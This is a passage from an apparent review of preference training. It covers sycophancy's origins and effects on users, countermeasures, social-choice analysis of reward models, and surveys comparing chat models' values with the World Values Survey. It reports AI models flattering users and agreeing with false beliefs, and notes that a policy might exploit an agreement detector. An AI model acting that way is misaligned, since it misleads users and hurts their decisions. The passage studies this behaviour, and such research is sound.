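Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Base models already gave in under pressure, which suggests that pretraining text is a source of this behavior. Most of the social sycophancy had appeared by the end of SFT. In Olmo 3, opinion-matching rose most in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

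This is the best evidence against blaming preference training alone, but it doesn't rule out preference training as a cause. In the earlier study of Olmo 3's preference pairs, which used a different test, sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Yang and colleagues also found that the chosen answers in all three models' preference data were more sycophantic than the rejected ones, judging by the models' internal activations. Much of the SFT data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so people's preferences may have already influenced the three models during SFT. Unlike the GPT-4o update, none of the three open models trained on live user ratings.

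The system prompt clearly affects flattery, since OpenAI used one to reduce the problem before it had restored the old model. That doesn't mean the earlier prompt caused the problem, because a prompt can reduce flattery that has another cause.

OpenAI reported that memory sometimes worsened sycophancy, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in a controlled test of 14 models. Adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect. The users were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use could be quite different.

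### What flattery does to users

In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues measured the effects of flattery in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, were more willing to use it again, and rated its answers 9% higher in quality. Whether the chatbot's style was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how right people felt or to their willingness to repair the relationship.

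Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a more reassuring result by including people who had no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants first said which way they leaned on choices such as investments and charitable giving, then made their decisions. An ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. A deliberately more sycophantic version weakened this effect but didn't drive people further apart than having no chatbot.

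The two results are compatible, partly because a chatbot can add facts to a decision about investments but has only one side's account of a quarrel. The experiments also make different comparisons, and flattering advice can be worse than frank advice but better than no advice.

It is less clear how much flattery people want. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) suggests a reason. People trusted chatbots less if they seemed obsequious and more if they seemed excited, but uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. Ratings may therefore discourage obvious fawning but not agreement with a user's mistakes, which is harder to notice.

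The benefits of flattery seem limited over longer periods. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people as they discussed personal dilemmas with AI over weeks. Sycophantic AI consistently made them feel good in the moment, but they did not become more intellectually humble or more connected to the people around them.

### Current scores and countermeasures

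Recent models vary widely in how often they agree with users inappropriately. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, the rate without a user profile ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and some Claude models were close to zero. The average rate was 34% when users seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when they seemed open to it, so models tended to agree inappropriately most often with the people least likely to question them. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

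Several countermeasures have reduced sycophancy in tests. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation shown to the Claude 2 reward model, best-of-$n$ sampling selected less sycophantic replies. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward had a similar effect. They also derive the smallest agreement penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but haven't tried it in training. The penalty would need a reliable detector of undue agreement, which a policy might learn to exploit.

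Instructing the chat model takes fewer resources. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article on people's taste for agreeable AI, describes a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling the model not to simply agree reduced delusion-affirming replies by 73.8%. Warning users may also help. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations in which users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic were much less likely to spiral into a false belief, though some still did.

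Developers may lose some goodwill by making a model less flattering. In the experiments in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction with an objective assistant at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one, and trusted the objective assistant less. Training on those ratings would make a model less objective.

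## What the mathematics says when raters disagree

Preference data record only which answer won, so they don't distinguish a rater's mistake, such as rewarding flattery about a false belief, from a difference in what raters want. For example, two raters who disagree about whether a condolence should mention God may both be right about what they would want to hear. Researchers use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences become collective decisions, to work out what a single reward model learns from people who want different things.

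### How a small majority becomes a large one

Suppose the reference model gives the grieving user the religious and the secular answer equally often, and 55% of labellers prefer the secular one. The score gap that best fits their choices is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. The formula for the best policy then gives the secular answer odds of $(55/45)^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Secular answer under the best policy |
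|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |
| 0.02 | 99.996% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two answers. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer that answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The paper gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of β. When β is 0.1 and 80% of people prefer one answer, the policy gives the other about once in a million replies.

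The rule describes the optimum, which training may not reach. The result depends on the reference model as well as on β. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly vanishes when the reference model is already confident. With β at 0.1, the 55% majority raises the probability of the secular answer from 50% to 88%, but if the probability starts at 99%, it rises only to 99.9%.

Amplification can be reasonable. If the model has no information about the user, always giving the secular answer suits 55% of people, while matching the 55/45 split suits only 50.5%. But the same 45% lose out every time. Some of the disagreement may also be error. Slocum and colleagues note that researchers attribute much of the disagreement in Anthropic's public comparisons to random noise, which a bias towards the majority helps to remove. The reward model can't separate noise from real disagreement,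 because a 55/45 split looks the same whether 45% of people want the religious answer or everyone is nearly undecided.

A developer could set β to 1 to keep the proportions, but this would also keep the reference model's tendencies. If the reference model gave the religious answer 90% of the time, the secular answer would end up at 12%. Slocum and colleagues therefore split the KL penalty into one term that rewards variety, with weight α, and another that rewards closeness to the reference model, with weight β. The optimum becomes proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$. With α at 1 and β at 0.1, the secular answer would end up at about 50%. In practice, they found that quality fell when α was that high, and they recommend a value between β and 1.

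### Average win rates and hidden context

With three answers, pooled comparisons can override a majority. Suppose 51% of labellers rank the religious answer first, the mixed one second and the secular one last. The other 49% rank the mixed answer first, the secular one second and the religious one last.

| Answer | Wins against religious | Wins against mixed | Wins against secular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
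| Religious | – | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Mixed | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% |
| Secular | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% |

Labellers prefer the religious answer to each rival by 51% to 49%. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair ranks the mixed answer first, 0.71 points above the religious one. This gap means the model predicts that 67% of labellers prefer the mixed answer to the religious one, when only 49% do. If β is 0.1 and both answers start equally likely, the policy would give the mixed answer about 1,200 times as often as the religious one.

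The loss is at its minimum only when each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. The predicted rate rises with the answer's score, so the answer with the highest average win rate must also have the highest score. Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality between predicted and observed win rates back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

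Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to RLHF. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a labeller's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include the labeller's religion and the instruction the labeller was following. Anthropic's public data, for instance, combine choices made for helpfulness with choices made for harmlessness. They prove that Bradley–Terry training averages over all hidden context by the Borda count, assuming unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly, and a score for each answer that can take any value.

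Changes to the data can reverse the order. In the example, the religious answer would come first if pairs of the religious and mixed answers were more than about 25 times as common as either of the other pairs. It would also come first if the developer collected several votes on each pair and kept only the majority verdict, because the religious answer wins both of its majority contests. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do this before fitting the reward model, treating the minority's votes as noise. The fit then follows a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by the number of majority contests they win.

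The Borda count may be right to pick the mixed answer in this example, since that answer is nobody's last choice, while the religious one is the last choice of 49%. The usual criticism of the rule is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% who favour the religious answer dishonestly ranked the mixed answer last, the average win rates would be 51% for the religious answer, 50% for the secular and 49% for the mixed, and their favourite would win.

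### Cycles and near-copies

Sometimes no single ranking fits the majority preferences. Suppose a third of labellers rank the answers religious, mixed, secular; a third rank them mixed, secular, religious; and a third rank them secular, religious, mixed. Each labeller is consistent, but two-thirds prefer religious to mixed, two-thirds prefer mixed to secular, and two-thirds prefer secular to religious. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, however many comparisons the developer collects.

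Suppose the data also includes a paraphrase of the secular answer that labellers consider exactly as good as the original. The mixed answer's average win rate rises from 50% to 56%, because it now has two rivals that it usually beats, and the religious answer's falls to 44%. The mixed answer now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce paraphrases constantly, so the number of versions of each view in the data may partly determine which view wins. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, and prove that adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores. The guarantee depends on a measure of how similar two answers are, which someone has to choose. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most other work in this field treats answers as a plain list with no such measure.

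Nash learning from human feedback, the game between two policies described earlier, handles the cycle better because it doesn't use scores. Without a KL penalty, its solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery: a set of probabilities that no other set beats on average. In the cycle, this solution gives each view one-third of the replies. If an exact copy of the secular answer is added, the two share the secular third. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the result, even when they are extremely close.

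However, a Nash policy doesn't protect minorities. If one answer beats every other, even by 51 to 49, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. A KL penalty softens this, but less so when β is small. In the first example, with a 55% majority, the Nash policy gives the secular answer 62% of the time when β is 0.1, compared with 88% under RLHF. When β is 0.01, the Nash policy gives it 99% of the time.

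### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to 80% of users by 0.1 points each and raises it by 1 point each for the other 20%. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 0.12 points, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so preference training would teach the chatbot to leave it out.

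Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people simply pick the answer they like better, no algorithm can always recover which answer has the higher average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. However, the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. This condition is plausible for careless mistakes but much less so for religion, where opinions are likely to be far more divided about some answers than others. They also acknowledge that giving full weight to strong feelings is dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

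If people choose partly at random, their choices reveal something about how strongly they prefer one answer to another, since someone who hardly cares will choose less consistently. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this helps. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(x) - u(y)))$, where $u$ gives that person's values. The constant $\eta$, the same for everyone, measures how sharply people choose. (The paper calls it $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve to the average value of the policy the method learns.

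Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η is 4.6, so that a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. Let 2.3% of people value one particular answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The few strong preferences exactly offset the many weak ones, so every answer wins half its comparisons. The special answer has an average value of about 0.023 and the others about 0.01, but nothing in the data identifies it. Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per person and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

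$$D = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}},$$

which is 2.34 in this case.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D$ | $D$ |
| RLHF and DPO | More than $D$, at most $D^2$ | Can grow exponentially with η |

When η is 4.6, $D^2$ is about 5.5. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair aren't drawn independently.

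These are worst cases, for a single prompt, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that can take any permitted form. The exponential result also requires that the answers people compare differ greatly from the answers the reference model gives. In the proof, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the reference model almost never produces, so the fit gets the order of the two common answers wrong. InstructGPT's labellers mostly compared answers from the SFT model itself, and the distortion of RLHF in that situation is an open question. The results are therefore a good reason to study Nash learning, but they don't show that it would serve real users better.

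Real raters may not choose as the theory assumes, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that, in a set of harm ratings, the least consistent annotators were systematically more permissive than the most consistent ones, so their inconsistency wasn't just random noise around a shared view. In simulations that drew five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11.

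Collecting slightly more data from each rater would help. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under some conditions, two comparisons from each person can be enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. How long a person takes to decide also gives information about how much they care.

### Scoring the spread of opinion

Instead of one score per answer, a reward model could estimate how widely people's scores vary. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, called distributional preference learning, the model gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Its loss for a pair in which the labeller chose $a$ over $b$ is

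$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer can then look for answers with a wide spread, or rank answers by a low percentile instead of the mean. If opinions of the religious answer range from delight to offence and nobody minds the mixed one, the mixed one will rank higher. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such a model on Anthropic's data and ranked answers by a low percentile, it preferred unsafe replies to manipulative prompts 20% of the time, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. A second version, which estimates a probability for each of several possible scores instead of a mean and a standard deviation, did so 13% of the time.

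The standard deviations are hard to learn from comparisons. For a single pair, doubling both standard deviations and the gap between the means leaves the loss unchanged, so the model can learn the standard deviations only from the win rates of many pairs taken together. Ranking by a low percentile also strengthens the Borda count's tendency to favor inoffensive answers.

### Raising the worst-off group

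*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) starts from the egalitarian rule that society should do the best it can for whoever is worst off. It learns a separate reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and looks for the policy that maximises

$$\min_u\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_u(y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Suppose religious users score the religious answer 1 and the secular one 0, and secular users do the reverse. If we ignore the penalty, the best policy gives each answer half the time, even if one group has 99% of the users. Some people will see this disregard for group size as the point of the method, and others as its main fault.

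A more technical objection to the max-min rule is that comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant. Adding 1 to both of the secular group's scores fits its choices equally well, but the group then scores at least 1 whatever the policy does. The religious group now scores lower unless the policy gives the religious answer every time, so the rule selects that policy. The rule therefore needs a way to compare one group's scores with another's, which the raters' comparisons can't provide.

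*MaxMin-RLHF* also concludes that no single reward can align a model with diverse preferences. This is true if alignment means giving each group what it most wants. But a single reward can rank the mixed answer first, and both groups might accept that answer.

### Axioms for reward learning

Another approach is to list properties that any fair method should have and check which methods have them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) begins with two. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to score one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it.

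When each answer can have any score, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the first axiom, as the Borda count does. Ge and colleagues prove that it can violate both axioms when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, even if every rater ranks all the answers. In their construction, two answers that all raters rank the same way have nearly identical features, so ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. Disagreements about other answers determine the weights, which reverse the raters' unanimous ranking of this pair. The result also holds for a wide class of similar losses.

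They also construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. It considers only the answers that some set of weights can rank first, and puts first the one that wins the most majority contests. It then fills each later place in the same way, never reversing a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since proposed an algorithm that handles incomplete rankings and cycles. It violates the axioms less often than Bradley–Terry training but doesn't eliminate violations.

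The proofs show that violations can happen, not that they are common, and developers usually train the features along with the weights. The second axiom is also open to dispute. In the 51/49 example, it requires the religious answer to come first, so anyone who prefers the compromise must reject the axiom.

### Which groups count, and who decides

The choice of rule alone can determine what the grieving user reads. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the 51/49 example, with equal starting probabilities.

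| Rule | Religious | Mixed | Secular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit to all votes, β = 1 | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| Bradley–Terry fit to all votes, β = 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Bradley–Terry fit to majority verdicts | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nash policy, no KL penalty | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Max-min, no KL penalty | 33% | 67% | 0% |

The max-min row assumes that each group scores its first choice 1, its second 0.5 and its last 0. Different scores would change the shares.

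Methods that protect groups also require someone to list the groups. If a developer divides users by age, a religious minority spread across all ages may not appear as a group. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove that one policy can achieve the distortion $D$ for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap, by giving different people different answers. The number of comparisons needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but rises in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. The developer must name the groups before training, and the model must be told or infer which of them a user belongs to. For the grieving user, that would include their religion.

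*Hidden Consensus* (2026) adds that even methods designed for diversity can end up keeping only one of several acceptable answers. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) avoid this by having the developer state how often each perspective should appear; training then maximises reward while staying close to those shares. They prove that the best such policy changes only the balance between perspectives and keeps RLHF's choice of answers within each one. The proof holds for an even split, the labellers' 51/49, or the share of believers in the user's country, so it gives the developer no reason to choose one over another.

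## Surveys of people's values and models' answers

To match a model's answers to the balance of opinion in a country, a developer needs to know what people there prefer and how the model currently answers. Some researchers have asked people to choose between chatbots' replies, much as labellers do. Others have put questions from opinion polls to chat models and compared the models' answers with those of a population.

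### Who prefers which model

PRISM is a collection of conversations between chat models and people whose backgrounds are on record. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each participant filled in a questionnaire and then, ideally, had six conversations with the models: two on any topic, two on something that mattered to their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four models, drawn from a set of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with their favourite model. This produced 8,011 conversations.

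Participants agreed far more about the importance of accuracy than about whether a model should reflect their own values. On a scale of importance from 0 to 100, they gave factual, fluent and helpful answers average ratings between 86 and 89. They gave reflecting their own values an average of 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides.

The models' ranking depended on the subject and the region. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall. However, random groups of 100 participants also ranked the leading models quite differently, so some of the regional shifts may be due to chance. Refusals lowered a reply's score, as did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" to a lesser extent, so a low rank didn't necessarily mean that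 people disliked a model's values.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting different groups choose one model for everyone. When only men from the American sample chose, the other participants tended to get a model they liked less. Having 100 white participants choose was slightly better for the population as a whole than having a representative group of 100 do so, but it was worse for participants who weren't white.

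Even the most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the time when it was among the four on offer. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. They are probably right, but the 45% is weak evidence, because chance alone would give 25% and two people with identical tastes could disagree about a model if it happened to write one of them a poor reply. Comparing people who asked the same thing gives better evidence. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and within groups of matching prompts like this one, people still preferred different replies.

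PRISM's participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. The models are also old, and *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up, describes them as the frontier of 2023.

### Everyday requests in five countries

Meta's researchers ran a larger survey before they collected the *Community Alignment* dataset, and describe it in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for productivity tips or help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers to each in their own language. Three answers expressed different values, and the fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

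Most of the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey (WVS). One runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family, national pride and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, which give these less weight. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, equality and a say in decisions. For each request, two answers represented opposite ends of a dimension and a third was balanced. The researchers scored a secular or self-expressive choice as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores.

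In every country, most people averaged close to the balanced point, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners. The countries looked very similar, which is surprising because the same two dimensions separate them clearly in the WVS. The researchers suggest this is because their study used everyday requests, while the WVS asks about matters such as God and abortion. If the result holds for condolences, knowing a grieving user's country would help little in predicting which reply they wanted.

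The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and let them answer freely. A GPT-4o judge decided whether each answer was more secular, or more self-expressive, than the balanced one that people had seen. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. The main result is that the models matched only 41% of people's preference scores. The researchers took the lowest score that any model had on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure doesn't mean that the other 59% dislike the models' answers.

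The contrast between varied people and uniform models is probably real, but the method exaggerates it in at least two ways. First, each person answered only about seven questions on each dimension, if the questions were divided evenly. Someone who picked at random among the three written answers would average 0.5, give or take about 0.15, so some of the spread among people is chance. The models' scores were averaged over all the questions, so chance affected them much less. Second, the judge had to pick a side, so it usually counted a model's answer as fully secular even if it was only slightly more secular than the balanced one.

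The main analysis also leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer, because the default upset an otherwise even mix of values. The researchers published a second version that includes these cases. But people who pick the default are choosing what a chat model ordinarily writes, and the 41% figure excludes those choices.

An earlier, smaller study makes it less likely that the differences among people are only noise. About 200 people in each country read sets of answers and wrote their own, and they differed most on the two dimensions.

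The models' lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' Hindi responses shifted towards traditional and survival values. When prompted in English to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B generated text praising civic engagement and inclusivity. When prompted in Hindi, it generated text emphasizing that Wikipedia is free and accurate and saves time.

This uniformity also affects the data that developers collect. When a model wrote four answers to the same English request, the set included an answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Labellers can't choose an answer that no model has written, which limits what preference training on such data can teach.

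### Models on the cultural map

The WVS allows a much wider comparison, though its questions aren't about chatbots. Researchers often use the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists their topics as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, independence in children, and the choice between material and other national goals. The answers place each country on the map's two dimensions, and a model's answers to the same questions place it there too.

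The best-known study of this kind is *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024), by Tao and others. They tested five of OpenAI's GPT models and found that all five gave answers close to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They also told the models to answer as a person from a particular country, which brought the later models' answers closer to people's real ones for 71–81% of countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026).

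Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi–Chinese project. Ten answered enough questions to get a position. All ten were on the self-expressive side, but six were on the secular side and four, including GPT-4o mini, were on the traditional side. The lean towards self-expression is therefore better established than the lean towards secular values, at least when models answer survey questions.

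A model's overall position can also hide large differences between questions. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) tested PaLM, a Google model from 2022, on whether people would object to homosexual neighbours. Its answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands.

### What changes when the prompt names a country

Current models contain a good deal of information about how countries differ. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared WVS results from 40 countries with the answers of four current models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked each model what percentage of a population would choose each answer. When the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' positions were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. Guessing the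 centre of the map for every country would have given a smaller average error of 0.40. When the prompt named the country, the models' average error fell to between 0.15 and 0.24.

Some of the bias remained, with all four models except Gemini still placing countries too far towards self-expression. The models did best on Iran and worst on Thailand, with Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also among the five worst. Their answers for a country were often out of date, most closely matching a survey taken on average 4.5 to 7 years before the latest one. For ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced only 45–68% of the movement. Naming the year of the latest survey made almost no difference.

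These results measure how well a model can describe other people, not how it answers when nobody asks for a description. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 WVS questions to four models in 13 combinations of country and language, such as Egypt in Arabic and Kenya in English. One prompt just asked the question in the local language. The others also said that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the model to the survey, compared with asking in English without naming a country. The scale runs from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the model moved further away.

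| Model | Local language only | User's country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country prompts had nearly the same effect. But it closed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's original gap. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable because each model gave a single answer to each question. If half of a population chooses one end of a scale and half the other, any single answer is 0.5 away from theirs on average.

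GPT-5.4 could predict fairly well how people in Jordan or Egypt answered. When it learned the user's country, its own answers changed, but on average they hardly moved closer to that country's survey answers. Whether it should change its answers is a separate question, since Wedgwood and colleagues point out that users who tell a model their nationality aren't asking it for matching opinions.

The models improved most on religion, where countries clearly differ, and least on trust in institutions and on democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 missed China's unusually high trust in institutions. Gains were smallest for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, probably because the models' ordinary answers for those countries needed only a few small corrections.

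A model's origin is a poor guide to whose answers it can predict. When predicting responses in three Arab countries, Jais, an Arabic-focused model, moved slightly away from the survey answers (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved closer by 0.114. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model, and none did best on its home country. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, made its largest error on Chinese respondents, but it was much smaller than the other two, which may explain some of its poor performance.

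### Moral judgements and instruction tuning

Some evidence suggests that models trained to follow instructions reflect moral opinion around the world better than base models do. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared about 20 models with the WVS, which covers 19 behaviours such as divorce and tax fraud, and with a 2013 Pew Research Center survey. For most models, they measured whether a sentence such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" was more probable than the same sentence with "never". They correlated these results with the survey responses, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no relation.

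GPT-4o scored 0.50 on the WVS and 0.62 on the Pew survey, and an instruction-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters scored 0.44 and 0.57. The largest GPT-2 model tested, a base model, scored 0.01 and −0.26. But Llama 3.3 70B Instruct scored close to zero on both surveys, and Dolly, another instruction-tuned model, scored −0.25 on the WVS.

These correlations are weak evidence of how well models capture national differences, because they pool all countries and behaviours. A model could score well by rating theft as worse than divorce, as people nearly everywhere do, even if its ratings reflected no differences between countries.

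The results also don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. The better models were often larger and had different training data, and the researchers had to ask the GPT chat models for a numerical rating because they couldn't see those models' word probabilities. They included the base model BLOOM and its instruction-tuned relative BLOOMZ to test tuning directly, but they report a usable WVS result only for BLOOM and a Pew result only for BLOOMZ, and the BLOOM they tested was about 300 times as large as the BLOOMZ. Instruction tuning also usually includes SFT, so even a well-controlled comparison wouldn't show what preference training had added.

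### How much the answers depend on the question

All these comparisons assume that a model has a position to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 opinion questions and changed only the presentation, for instance by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Two researchers using different formats could therefore place the same model near different countries.

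Models' answers to indirect questions were no more stable. Khan and colleagues had models judge pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. The tone the models appeared to favour changed, considerably on some dimensions, when they had to give reasons first or when the prompt told them to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

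Telling the models to answer as people from a particular country also worked badly. The models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. Automatically optimising the prompt reduced this to about twice as far, so the answers of another country, even a distant one, would still have been a better guide than the model's. Some of this distance probably comes from comparing a country's average, which tends to fall between the options, with a model's choice of one option.

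The most striking example concerns an earlier finding by Mazeika and others that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences when the model had to choose a side, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. A researcher can therefore conclude that the model favours some nationalities or that it is impartial, depending on whether the neutral option is included. The neutral answers don't prove that the model is impartial, since a person can also say "no preference" and still lean one way when pressed.

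The problem persists in newer models. Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the ten map questions with 30 versions of the instructions, written in neutral, friendly or combative tones. Changing the tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on their map, comparable to the distance between countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different rating from its first one under 25 of the 29 other versions. Some models refused to answer. Llama 3.1 8B wouldn't rate homosexuality or abortion, two of the questions that separate countries most, under any version.

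Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise in each model's answers, from random variation and wording together, with the spread between the models' average answers. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases (42%), which is a good reason not to rank models by their exact positions. It is weaker evidence against the shared lean towards self-expression, because the spread shrinks when models agree. If all 12 models had the same average answer, even a tiny amount of noise would exceed the spread.

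### Better ways of asking

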